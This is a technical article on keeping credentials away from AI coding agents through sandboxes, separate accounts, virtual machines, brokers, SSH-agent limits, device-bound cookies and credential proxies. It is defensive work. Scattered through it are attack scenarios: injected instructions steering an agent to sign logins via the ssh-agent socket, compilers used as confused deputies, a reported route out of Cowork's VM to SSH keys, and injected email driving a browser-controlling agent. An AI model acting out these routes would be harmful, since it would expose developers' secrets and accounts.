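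Other vendors describe similar gaps in their own exclusions. The sandbox in Kilo, a coding agent for VS Code and the command line, doesn't restrict reading. Kilo's file-reading tool asks before opening `.env` files, but its vendor warns that a search, shell command or build script may still read a file that the tool can't. For stronger confidentiality, the vendor advises removing sensitive files or running the agent where it can't read them, such as under a separate account.

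Roy quotes two more examples of these limits. GitHub's content exclusion keeps chosen files out of its Copilot assistant's code suggestions and chat, but as of October 2026 it didn't work in the versions of Copilot that run commands, which are the command-line tool and agent mode in code editors. Cursor acknowledged that its terminal and MCP tools could still reach code listed in `.cursorignore`. To keep terminal commands from reading those files, a Cursor user also needs the sandbox's narrower read setting.

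### What happened to one deny list

Roy also recorded how his permission rules changed over five weeks of normal use. The rules protected the same two paths throughout. Each rule paired one command name with one path, so he had to think of every command that might read a file.

| Revision | Total rules | New command names |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 14 | (10 names at the start) |
| First | 488 | 118 |
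| Second | 540 | 13 |
| Third | 556 | 4 |
| Fourth | 586 | 0 |

The falling number of new names doesn't mean that the list was nearly complete. The fourth revision added no names but 30 rules, because fifteen commands already on the list had been blocked for the protected folder but not for the single protected file. The rule language had no way to require equal protection for both paths. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files, which prevents that error but doesn't supply a command name that nobody has thought of.

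The rules also blocked work unnecessarily. Over about seven weeks, Claude Code refused 64 commands, 54 of which were several commands chained together on one line. Only one part of each chain had triggered a rule, but the harness refused the whole line. Most refusals had little to do with secrecy. Roy classified 28 as attempts to go beyond a permitted area and 26 as destructive actions such as deletions. Four involved a protected file, and none blocked ordinary work on those files.

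These counts can't give a rate of false alarms, because Roy didn't count the commands that ran without trouble. His search also missed refusals by the built-in file tools. The counts do show a practical drawback of checking a command's text instead of each attempt to open a file. A sandbox would have let the harmless parts of the line run and refused only the forbidden read.

### Why a path rule can't tell the compiler from the agent

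A path rule contains only a path and an action, so it applies equally when Roy's compiler opens a model file and when the agent's shell does. The two reads differ in their purpose and in where the contents go.

Security researchers use the term "purpose-based access control" for rules that depend on why data is being read. Byun and Li (2008), whom Roy cites, listed three ways a system can learn the purpose. It can ask the person or program making the request, which requires trusting the answer completely. It can register each application for a fixed purpose, which doesn't suit complex programs that use data for several purposes. Or it can try to infer the purpose, which is hard to do accurately.

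Coding agents face the first two difficulties. Written instructions not to read a file work only if the agent cooperates, but a misreading or an injected instruction may be causing the read. Exempting the build from the read rules amounts to registering an application, but a build can do many things, and the agent writes the command that starts it. The operating system can determine which process opened a file and what started that process, but not why the process opened the file.

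Type enforcement bases access on a program's identity instead of its purpose. Boebert and Kain proposed it in 1985 as an alternative to hierarchical integrity policies such as Biba's. An administrator assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. Anything missing from the table is forbidden, so an auditor can check the whole policy by reading the table. SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, works this way and can move a process into a new domain when it starts a particular program. It could therefore let the compiler open the model files while denying the agent's shell access to them, but only an administrator can install such a policy.

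Even then, the agent could run the compiler and read its output. A compiler may quote a line of the source in an error message, and some of its output modes can reproduce the whole file. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Roy examined ActPlane, a 2026 system that tracks which process started which. The build fails if the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, but if the policy exempts the compiler, the agent can use that exemption to read the source.

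A complete solution would have to limit what information the compiler returns, as well as access to the files. Roy doesn't offer a way to enforce that limit, and he accepts that error messages and compiled code will reveal something about the models. An ordinary user can approximate the rule by keeping the files under a second account and letting the agent request builds from that account.

The laptop's test is harder to handle than Roy's compiler because the agent can edit the test, while the compiler is a fixed program. Allowing the test to read the `.env` file therefore allows any code the agent puts in the test to read it, even if the operating system could identify the test perfectly.

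## Giving the agent a separate machine or account

A container, a virtual machine or a second user account starts with almost none of the developer's files, and the developer adds what the task needs. Read rules instead start with access to the whole disk and block particular paths. How well the separation protects secrets depends on how strong the boundary is and what the developer shares across it.

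### What each boundary has to withstand

A container uses the same Linux namespaces as bubblewrap, but it starts from an image, a packaged file tree with its own system files and tools, instead of the machine's real root folder. The developer then mounts the project folder into the container. Processes in the container get their environment variables from its settings, so `GITHUB_TOKEN` is also left out unless someone passes it in.

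Processes in a container still send their system calls to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a flaw in that kernel could let code escape, and describes ways to reduce the risk, such as filtering system calls and running as an unprivileged user. A stronger option is gVisor, a program that intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so that an attacker has to break gVisor before reaching the real kernel. Pure computation runs at about full speed under gVisor, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files, as large builds and test suites often do, can be 10 to 200 times slower.

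A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Code that takes over the guest kernel must still break the hypervisor or the software that imitates disks and network cards to escape the virtual machine. Anthropic therefore doesn't consider virtual machines automatically safer than gVisor. A microVM leaves out most of the imitated hardware, which leaves an attacker less to exploit and makes it quick to start. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for some of its cloud services, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

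A second user account is the oldest of these boundaries. The agent's commands run on the same machine and kernel, but the operating system's ordinary permission checks keep them out of the developer's files.

| Boundary | What the agent's commands can read at the start | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Second account | System files and anything that other users may read | The host kernel and the permissions on every private file |
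| Container | Its image and the mounted folders | The host kernel and the container's settings |
| Container with gVisor | Its image and the mounted folders | gVisor, with the host kernel behind it |
| Virtual machine | Its own disk and the shared folders | The hypervisor, the imitated devices and the file sharing |

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but doesn't rank microVMs against macOS's Seatbelt because which is stronger depends on the attacker. Separate kernels also have a practical advantage, because an agent can have full administrator rights inside a microVM without having them on the laptop. Davidovich and colleagues saw their largest drops in success when agents lost administrator rights.

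### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Most users of Claude Cowork can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. The entire harness also ran there, so unlike Claude Code's harness, it couldn't grant a command an exception. Cowork mounted the user's chosen workspace folder and `.claude` folder in the virtual machine, while credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

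Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. All three modes let the agent read every file in the folder, so they differ only in how well they protect integrity. The no-delete mode stops the agent from deleting files, but presumably not from overwriting them. Anthropic also warns that such software must resolve symbolic links before it checks a path, because a link inside the chosen folder can point outside it.

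Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop and local MCP servers back to the host. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting had made Cowork unusable. With the loop on the host, Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem. The MCP servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some had to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

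Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits any code the agent runs. This is true of shell commands, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists file reads, file writes and web fetches among the loop's actions on the host, where a permission system inside the application controls them. Claude's file tools originally couldn't open the SSH key because it wasn't on the machine where they ran, whereas now Anthropic's own code blocks them. Local MCP servers are even less restricted, since Anthropic treats them like any other software the user installs.

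The virtual machine's own limit on file access was also weaker than it looked. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI found that the guest was connected to the Mac's whole filesystem. They found that only the guest kernel kept the agent to its chosen folder, so an agent that took over the guest could read SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix. The hypervisor had not failed. If the host had shared only the chosen folder, taking over the guest would have exposed no other files.

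By October 2026, Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Existing desktop installations could still run local sessions, but on the Pro and Max plans this applied only to tasks started on the device before 6 October. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, the newest version has no option to run tasks locally. Commands now run on a temporary machine at Anthropic, which can reach only the folders the user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. A kernel flaw on that machine no longer directly exposes the laptop's disk, but any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers. Text in a hosted model's context already went there, so the change matters most for files that a command would have processed locally without printing their contents.

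### SideKernel's two boundaries

Prasakis designed SideKernel, his microVM sandbox for macOS, assuming that the agent is hostile and has full control inside the sandbox. He distinguishes a south boundary, between the sandbox and the host, from a north boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine. The south boundary protects files that the user hasn't mounted. The north boundary keeps mounted data from leaving and protects other people's systems from the agent. On the laptop, the south boundary would protect the SSH key, but only the north boundary would protect the `.env` file.

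SideKernel automatically mounts the current folder with write access. The agent can request other files one at a time, and the user approves each request outside the sandbox. When a program in the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac. A hostile agent could offer a malicious service there, a risk Prasakis accepts. The network control is a switch that blocks everything except Claude's API. It has no allow list, so the developer would have to open the whole network to push a branch to GitHub.

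Prasakis compared SideKernel with other local microVM sandboxes in 23 tests based on the complaints in his user survey. A product passed a test if it had a built-in feature for the task, however awkward that feature was to use.

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup and logins (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
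| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis couldn't get a sixth product, VibeBox, to work. He developed SideKernel, wrote the tests and ran them himself. To limit his bias, he fixed the criteria in advance and scored only yes or no, but the complaints behind the tests had also guided SideKernel's design. The total gives pasting an image into Claude the same weight as restricting network destinations. The individual results are more useful than the tie for someone worried about secrets, because they show that SideKernel was the only product of the five without a network allow list. None of the tests covered whether an attacker could break out, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

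### Terok's container and its copy of the repository

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each task in its own container. The system uses Podman, a container program, in "rootless" mode, meaning without administrator rights on the host. The same container can run in a microVM instead, though this option was still experimental.

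A hostile program in the container could steal the key the agent needs to reach its model and the one it usually needs to reach the code host. The designers had at first expected the container to be enough, but they concluded that no such secret should be anywhere the agent can move freely. They added a firewall that blocks connections the user hasn't allowed and a vault that keeps credentials outside the container.

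They also put a copy of the Git repository between the agent and the original. For each task, Terok copies the project's main repository to a separate "gateway" on the host, and the agent pulls from and pushes to that copy. The developer reviews the result and forwards the acceptable changes. This mainly protects integrity, but it also keeps some secrets from the agent, because the agent gets only what is in Git. If the laptop's `.env` file is excluded from Git, as such files usually are, it never reaches the container. The test then fails because it has no database password, unless the developer supplies one another way.

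Vyskočil and colleagues trust the host kernel and Podman's isolation, and treat container escapes as out of scope. They also report no attack tests, so although the paper explains what to keep away from an agent, it provides no evidence of how well the container confines it.

### A second account for the agent

Codex on Windows already runs commands under separate accounts, which InfoQ (2026) names as `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, but OpenAI lets these accounts read the developer's profile folder. According to OpenAI, Codex's fallback mode runs commands with a restricted version of the user's own permissions instead of using separate accounts.

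Microsoft made a narrower choice for Copilot Actions, an experimental Windows feature that lets an agent operate apps. The agent works under its own account and can use only some of the user's folders (Microsoft, 2025). *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* lists these as Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music, along with any folder open to all logged-in users. The agent runs in a separate Windows session, which is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*.

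On a Windows version of the example laptop, this would hide the SSH and AWS folders, which normally sit elsewhere in the profile. But it would expose everything in Documents, including tax records and any other projects. The agent could also read a key file that the developer had downloaded and forgotten.

### A second account for the secrets

Roy considers the reverse arrangement for his flow solver, in which the agent stays where it is and the confidential model files move to a second account. A broker, a trusted program running under that account, builds the solver with those files and returns a filtered reply to the agent. The agent can't edit the build instructions and can only choose which version of its own code the broker builds. An ordinary user can set this up without changing the kernel's security policy.

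One drawback, as Roy accepts, is that error messages and compiled code reveal parts of the protected files. For example, the compiled program contains the models' numerical constants. Leaving out debugging information removes some other details, such as file paths. Keeping the files confidential therefore depends mostly on the filter on the reply, and every extra detail it lets through reveals more.

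The broker also hinders the cycle of editing, building and fixing that makes a coding agent useful. If it returns only "passed" or "failed", the agent has little to work from, but a full error message may include a line of the confidential file. Someone other than the agent must also maintain the build instructions. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits, but not when they are under development.

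A broker would suit the laptop's test less well. It could hold the database password and run the test, but the agent can edit the test to print the password. The broker could report only whether the test passed, which would reveal very little, but the agent needs the error message to fix the failing test as the developer asked.

### What stays within reach on the laptop

A developer can move the whole agent off the laptop's main system and give it only the project. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two ways of sharing a project with its microVMs. A direct mount lets the agent work on the developer's own files. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and can read the original but not change it. Terok's gateway is a third approach. The table assumes that the project keeps its `.env` file out of Git.

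| Secret | Docker, direct mount | Docker, clone mode | Terok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password in `.env` | Readable and changeable | Readable | Not copied in |
| Old passwords in the repository's history | Readable | Readable | Readable if the gateway has that history |
| SSH private key file, AWS file, browser data | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Absent unless the user passes it in | Absent unless the user passes it in | Absent unless the user passes it in |

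Clone mode still exposes the `.env` file, because Docker mounts the entire original folder, including files that Git ignores, to make the copy. Docker warns about this and recommends keeping secrets outside the working directory.

Moving the `.env` file doesn't help if someone committed an earlier version of it, because the agent can still read the repository's history. The developer would have to change the password or give the agent a copy of the project without its history. The source files can also include other credentials, such as package registry tokens and private keys, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the task needs. A direct mount can also expose a file from outside the project if someone has made a hard link to it inside the project.

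The developer may also bring secrets in for convenience. The agent has to push a branch, and mounting the SSH folder into the container is a quick way to make that work. The key is then as readable as it was at the start. Anthropic advises against mounting SSH or cloud credentials into its development container for Claude Code, a ready-made container that developers can open from their editor. The agent's own login can be at risk too. Anthropic warned in an older version of the instructions that, with permission prompts turned off, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Claude Code's credentials. (Docker's microVMs avoid both problems by default, because a proxy on the host adds the model provider's key and the sandbox can use the developer's SSH keys without reading them.)

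A direct mount also lets the agent affect the laptop through hooks and build scripts that the developer later runs outside the virtual machine. Docker advises treating the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, and notes that changed hooks don't appear in Git's usual diff. Clone mode is much better here, because nothing the agent writes reaches the original folder until the developer fetches it. Docker runs local MCP servers on the host, as Cowork does, so they remain outside the boundary, and it says users should treat them as trusted.

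### Setup, logins and lost visibility

Giving the agent a separate machine causes the top two complaints in Prasakis's survey, networking and repeated setup. After building Anthropic's development container, the developer has to sign in to Claude Code inside it or pass in credentials for a cloud provider. Tests can't reach a database on the laptop through `localhost`, just as they can't in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. Some work is impossible. For example, an agent inside SideKernel can't test a native Mac app because SideKernel runs Linux.

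Running the agent in a virtual machine also hides its activity from a company's security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. On a computer running Cowork's virtual machine, EDR can detect only a single hypervisor process and nothing that happens inside it. If the agent reads the `.env` file there and sends it out, the company's usual tools won't detect the read. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. EDR can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they run entirely outside the computers it covers.

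## Keys and browser sessions that can be used without being read

The developer's agent must log in to GitHub to push the branch, but it doesn't need a copy of the SSH key. Another program can hold the key, do the cryptographic work and return only the result. The developer can then hide the key file from the agent without breaking the push. Browsers have begun to protect logged-in sessions in a similar way.

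### Possessing a secret and using it

A command can use a secret, for example to log in, without possessing a copy of it. Anyone who has a copy of the developer's SSH key can use it from any computer until the developer revokes it. A command that can use the key but not read it must go through the program that holds the key each time. When the developer closes that program, the command loses access because it has no copy of the key.

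Even brief use of a key can do lasting damage. With one login, a hostile command could push malicious code to GitHub. On a server the developer runs, it could add an attacker's key to the list of accepted keys, and the attacker could then log in to the server without the developer's key. Preventing copies keeps the key confidential, but the systems that accept it need other protection for their integrity.

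This separation works easily for SSH keys because the server only needs proof that the user has the key. A password or an ordinary API token must itself be sent to the service, which is the job of a credential proxy.

### How an SSH agent logs in without revealing the key

An SSH agent is a program that holds private keys and signs data with them for other programs. It has nothing to do with AI. The usual one is `ssh-agent`, which comes with the OpenSSH software, and Miller, in *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, specifies how other programs communicate with it. On the laptop, a push over SSH works like this:

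1. Git starts the `ssh` program, which connects to GitHub. While they set up encryption, the two sides derive a session identifier, a value unique to this connection. GitHub signs it to prove its own identity.
2. `ssh` finds the local socket of `ssh-agent` through an environment variable and requests a list of keys. The reply contains only public keys and their labels.
3. `ssh` prepares a login request that names the account and the public key. It sends the session identifier and this request to `ssh-agent` for signing.
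4. `ssh-agent` computes the signature with the private key and returns it.
5. `ssh` sends the signature to GitHub, which checks it against the public key in the developer's account.

In symbols, with ‖ meaning that one piece of data follows another:

signature = Sign(private key, session identifier ‖ login request)

The session identifier serves as the server's challenge and differs for each connection, so GitHub would reject a signature copied from an earlier login. The private key stays inside `ssh-agent`, and the protocol has no standard request that returns it. Miller recommends that SSH agents prevent other processes from reading their memory, for example by disabling debugging.

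Loading a key into `ssh-agent` doesn't delete the key's file, however, so a command can still copy the key if the file is readable and has no passphrase. A password manager can remove the need for a file. The one described in Bitwarden's *SSH Agent* signs login challenges while the private keys stay in its vault. Gyorffy's *Your coding agent has your keys* recommends 1Password because a secret that the user must unlock isn't available by default to every process started from a terminal.

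### Why access to the socket is enough to log in

Suppose an injected instruction gets the AI agent to run a command that connects to the `ssh-agent` socket and requests a signature for a login to the developer's company server. By default, `ssh-agent` provides the signature. The protocol has no authentication of its own, and Miller warns that anyone who can communicate with an SSH agent can usually use its keys. File permissions can keep other accounts away from the socket, and `ssh-agent` can check which account is connecting, but the command passes both checks because it runs under the developer's account.

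This is the confused deputy problem, which also arose in Roy's fluid-flow project, where the coding agent could use the compiler to read confidential model files. Here `ssh-agent` is the deputy because it uses the key for a command that has no access to it, without checking whether the developer wanted the login. `ssh-agent` is working as intended. Miller describes its main purpose as preventing an attacker from copying the keys, and accepts that the attacker may still be able to use them.

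The request can even come from another computer, because SSH agent forwarding lets a remote machine use the keys held on the laptop. Miller's *SSH agent restriction* describes a typical attack, in which a user forwards their agent to a machine that an attacker controls and the attacker uses the keys to log in elsewhere. A command on the laptop that could reach both the socket and an attacker's server could relay requests in much the same way.

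A command can also use the socket to list the developer's keys or remove them all from `ssh-agent`. The standard recommends honouring removal requests whatever other limits apply, so that users can clear their keys quickly in an emergency. The command can request signatures as fast as the processor can make them, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out the key from small differences in timing. The SSH agent's cryptographic code therefore has to resist timing attacks.

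Web applications have the same problem. InfoQ's *The DPoP Storage Paradox* discusses DPoP, a standard that ties a web token to a key pair so that a stolen token is useless without the private key. A browser can store that key in a form no script can export, but a malicious script in the page can still sign with it by calling the browser's signing function.

### Limits on when and where a key can sign

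A developer can attach conditions to a key when loading it into an SSH agent. One is a lifetime, after which the SSH agent deletes the key from memory. Another is confirmation, which requires the user to approve each signature. The developer can also lock the whole SSH agent with a passphrase, which stops all signing until someone unlocks it.

Confirmation would catch a login request that appears while the developer is reading email, but it works less well if the request appears just as the developer expects a push. Miller wrote in January 2022 that confirmation is somewhat easy to phish because the popup can't show which server the login is for, though he expected later versions to show more information. Approval fatigue is also a problem when an agent makes many connections.

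Hardware security keys store the private key on a separate device, and many require a touch for each signature. Malware on the laptop can't copy the key or touch the device. But the touch only proves that someone is present, and a person waiting for their own push to finish may approve another login by mistake. Miller considers touch only slightly better than confirmation for this reason.

The security hardware built into a computer, such as the Secure Enclave on Macs or the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on most Windows machines, can also hold keys that nobody can export. This hardware prevents copying but doesn't necessarily require the user's approval before signing. If an SSH key stored there needs no fingerprint or password, any command that can reach the program managing it can still use it to sign.

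Destination limits are more useful for an AI agent because they don't depend on a person's attention. OpenSSH added them in version 8.9, and its *PROTOCOL.agent* specifies the format. The developer names the permitted servers when loading the key with `ssh-add`, which looks up each server's public host key in the developer's records and attaches it to the restriction.

At login, `ssh` passes `ssh-agent` the session identifier, the server's host key and the server's signature on the identifier. `ssh-agent` verifies the signature, checks that the login request belongs to the same session, and compares the host key with its list. A hostile command can't fake a connection to GitHub without GitHub's signature for that session. For connections made directly from the laptop, the server needs no new software.

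A key restricted to GitHub couldn't be used to log in to the company server. A command could still use it to push to any repository that accepts the key, because the restriction covers the server and username but not what happens after login. Narrowing the credential's permissions can help with that. As of Miller's 2022 description, a restricted key also couldn't sign Git commits, because `ssh-agent` can check a destination only in a login request. A developer who signs commits with SSH would need a second key.

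| Control | What it prevents | Does it work while the developer is away? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Use after the key expires | Yes, until then |
| Lock | All use while locked | No, because the agent can't push either |
| Confirmation for each signature | Use that the developer refuses | No |
| Destination limit | Logins to other servers | Yes |
| Hardware key with touch | Copying and silent use | No |
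| Secure Enclave or TPM, with no prompt | Copying | Yes, but a hostile command can use the key too |

An agent that has to push code overnight can use a key with a destination limit and a limited lifetime, ideally one kept in hardware that doesn't prompt for approval. The other controls prevent misuse by requiring a person, so they also block unattended pushes. If the developer is going to review the branch in the morning anyway, the simplest choice is to require a touch to use the key and leave the push until then.

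### When a sandbox blocks the SSH agent

A sandbox can prevent this kind of misuse by blocking the socket, but Git may then need to read the key file. In October 2026, Anthropic advised Claude Code users on Linux whose pushes failed to check that the file is readable. If a developer fixes the push by removing a rule that blocks reading `~/.ssh`, any sandboxed command can copy the key.

A passphrase on the file would make a copy much less useful, but Git would then need the passphrase for each login. An agent working alone couldn't supply it unless the developer had put it somewhere the agent could read.

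| How the developer makes the push work on Linux | Can a sandboxed command copy the key? | Can it log in with the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the key file readable | Yes | Yes |
| Hide the file and allow the socket | No | Yes, on servers that the network rules allow |
| Hide the file, block the socket and run Git outside the sandbox | No | No, but the agent can still use the key through Git |
| Hide the file, block the socket and push by hand | No | No |

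Allowing the socket is safer than leaving the key file readable, especially if the key is limited to certain destinations. The developer should open only that socket if possible, because Claude Code's setting that opens every Unix socket would also open Docker's, which provides a way out of the sandbox. Running Git outside the sandbox protects the key file from other commands but gives Git the developer's full access. It can also be unreliable. Claude Code matches the text of the whole command, so a push that the agent combines with a change of folder stays inside the sandbox and may fail.

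On Linux without the optional seccomp filter, commands may still be able to connect to `ssh-agent` after a developer hides the SSH folder, unless the `ssh-agent` socket is also in a hidden folder. Commands that connect to it can use the key to log in but can't copy it.

Allowing the socket doesn't help on macOS because, according to Anthropic, Git's SSH connection can't authenticate to Claude Code's sandbox proxy there. The developer still has to run Git outside the sandbox or use HTTPS with a token, and the token needs its own protection.

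### Browser cookies and the keys that encrypt them

A website gives the browser a session cookie after the user logs in, and the browser sends it with each later request. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) points out that passwords, second factors and passkeys all lead to the same result, a cookie that is just a short string of characters. The cookie is a bearer secret, meaning it works for whoever presents it.

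Browsers encrypt stored cookies but must decrypt them many times a day without asking the user, so the protection depends on which programs can get the decryption key. Google (2024) explained that Chrome uses the strongest storage each operating system offers: the Keychain on macOS, a system wallet such as kwallet or gnome-libsecret on Linux, and the Data Protection API (DPAPI) on Windows. The macOS Keychain can tie an item to a particular app. DPAPI protects data from other users of the computer but not from malicious programs running as the same user.

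Codex's use of separate accounts on Windows may accidentally protect browser sessions. OpenAI lets these accounts read the developer's profile folder, so a command could copy Chrome's cookie file, but DPAPI should refuse to decrypt it for a different account. Codex's fallback mode doesn't use separate accounts, so it wouldn't have this protection.

In July 2024, Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome 127 on Windows, starting with cookies. A service with system privileges records Chrome's identity in the encrypted data and checks the identity of any program that later requests decryption. An ordinary command running as the developer fails the check. Google acknowledged that malware could get around the check by gaining system privileges or injecting code into Chrome, but expected security software to notice either more easily than an ordinary file read.

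Google's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* reports that after Chrome added App-Bound Encryption, more attackers began to extract cookies through remote debugging, a feature that lets another program control the browser. Since version 136, Chrome has blocked remote debugging of the default data folder when a program requests it at startup. It still allows debugging of a separate folder, which has a different encryption key. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* describes malware that bypassed App-Bound Encryption another way in 2026, and notes that other malware had already bypassed it.

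These attacks require more than reading a file, so the encryption still helps against a careless agent or a simple script. It is weaker against a determined attacker who can run code under the developer's account. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) concludes that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system once sophisticated malware has access to the machine.

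### Sessions tied to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) limit how long a thief can use a stolen cookie. When the user logs in to a site that supports DBSC, Chrome creates a key pair for that session in the computer's security hardware and gives the site the public key. The site issues a cookie that expires soon. To get a new one, Chrome must prove that it has the private key, which can't leave the device.

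Ackerman and colleagues report a significant fall in theft among protected sessions, but give no figures. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), describes attacks the design doesn't prevent. Malware can still use the session while it is on the device, and any program running as the user can probably get the hardware to sign. Malware that is already interfering with the browser when the session begins can tie the session to a key the attacker controls.

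DBSC therefore helps prevent an attacker from using a stolen session on another machine, but it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because malware on the developer's laptop can still get the browser to use the session. DBSC is still useful because an attacker who has to keep working from the laptop is easier to detect and loses access when the developer removes the malware.

Coverage depends on both the browser and the website. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives Chrome 145 as the first version to support DBSC on Windows, while the later announcement by Ackerman and colleagues gives 146, probably because the release was gradual. In August 2026, Helme found that Chrome's source code enabled DBSC by default only on Windows. Chrome 147 had begun to add it on macOS in stages, with some users left without it for comparison.

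| Protection in Chrome | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for encryption keys, July 2024 | DPAPI, with App-Bound Encryption added | Keychain | System wallet |
| DBSC, August–September 2026 | On by default | Arriving in stages | Off by default |

Websites also have to add support. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. Report URI, a web security service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September, and Helme believes it was one of the first sites outside Google to do so. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were tied to a device. Its users are mostly developers and security professionals, so the share may differ on other sites. Browsers that don't support DBSC use an ordinary cookie and don't warn the user.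 On the example Linux laptop, the developer should assume that a copied cookie will work elsewhere.

### Agents that operate a logged-in browser

None of this protection applies when the agent controls the browser. If the agent clicks "send" in the developer's email, Chrome attaches the session cookie as usual. App-Bound Encryption doesn't block this because Chrome is decrypting its own data, and DBSC doesn't detect it because the request comes from the right device with the right key. To the website, the request looks like the developer's own. The browser is now the confused deputy, and its authority extends to every site where the developer is logged in.

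This arrangement is becoming easier to set up. According to BestHub's *How Chrome 146’s New MCP Feature Disrupts AI Browser Automation*, Chrome 146 lets an AI agent control the user's running browser session if the user turns on a setting. Previously, people who wanted an agent to use their accounts often had to copy cookies into a separate browser. Controlling the existing session avoids those copies, but it gives the agent access to every account in the session, including those the task doesn't need.

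An agent that can read the developer's email can often reset passwords on other services and open the confirmation links. An email from a stranger can also contain an injected instruction, so a single browser tab can supply all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

A shell sandbox can't limit what an agent does in the browser, since the browser runs outside it. When Claude controls the screen, Anthropic uses prompts that ask the user to approve each application. Approving the browser for one website may therefore expose the others too, unless the agent's browser tools separately restrict which sites it can use.

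The most dependable precaution is to give the agent a separate browser profile and log in there only to the accounts the task requires. If the developer isn't logged in to email there, an injected instruction can't get the agent to read it through that profile. The agent can still do anything the logged-in accounts allow, so the developer should also require it to ask for confirmation before it sends, buys or deletes anything.

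## Proxies that add credentials outside the sandbox

An SSH key can stay inside a program that signs with it, but an access token has to be sent to GitHub with each request. A credential proxy adds the token outside the sandbox. The agent's commands use a placeholder that is useless to a thief, and the proxy replaces it with the real token when a request goes to an approved destination.

### One request through Claude Code's proxy

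Suppose the developer wants the agent to open a pull request on GitHub once the test passes. In the personal settings file, the developer marks `GITHUB_TOKEN` for masking and names `api.github.com` as the one host that may receive the real token. The developer also adds that host to the sandbox's allowed domains and turns on a setting called `network.tlsTerminate`, which Anthropic still described as experimental in October 2026. The request then takes this route:

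1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session, which it calls a sentinel, and sandboxed commands find it in `GITHUB_TOKEN` in place of the token.
2. GitHub's command-line tool reads the variable and builds a request with the placeholder in its login header.
3. The tool connects through the sandbox's proxy. The proxy checks the hostname against the allowed domains and ends the encrypted connection itself, so that it can read the request.
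4. The proxy finds the placeholder, checks that `api.github.com` may receive this token, and substitutes the real value.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it to GitHub.

If an agent runs a command that prints all its environment variables, as the assistant in Udinmwen's report did, the output contains the placeholder instead of the credential, and so do the context, the model provider's copy of it and the transcript on disk.

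A push over HTTPS goes to `github.com`, so the developer would have to list that host too. Git encodes the username and token together before sending them, so a proxy has to decode the login header to find the placeholder. It is worth testing a push before relying on masking for it.

A mask, like an entry that removes a variable, applies only to sandboxed commands, so anything that runs outside the sandbox still has the real token.

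### Hosts that don't get the real token

The list of allowed domains determines where a command can connect, and each credential's `injectHosts` list determines where its real value can go.

| Request | What the destination receives |
|---|---|
| To `api.github.com`, which is on both lists | The real token |
| To a documentation site that is only an allowed domain | The placeholder |
| To a host that nobody has allowed | Nothing, because the proxy refuses the connection |
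| To `api.github.com` with TLS termination off | The placeholder, so GitHub rejects the login |

The second row depends on whether the developer has filled in `injectHosts`. If a masked credential has no such list, the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to every allowed domain. If the developer had allowed a documentation site, a hostile command could then send the token there.

The failure in the last row is safe because the token never leaves the proxy, but it is confusing because the developer sees a failed login and may suspect an expired token. Claude Code's `claude doctor` command reports the missing setting.

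### Why the proxy has to end the encrypted connection

A credential proxy has to read and change encrypted requests, which TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, is partly designed to prevent. When a program connects to GitHub, it checks that a trusted authority has signed the server's certificate for GitHub's name. An ordinary proxy can pass the encrypted traffic along but can't read or change it. To substitute a token, a credential proxy has to answer the program with its own certificate for GitHub's name, decrypt the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub.

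The program accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that signed it. In its general guide to deploying agents, Anthropic therefore tells people who build such a proxy to install that authority's certificate in the agent's trust store. Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and reject the connection until someone adds the proxy's authority to that list too.

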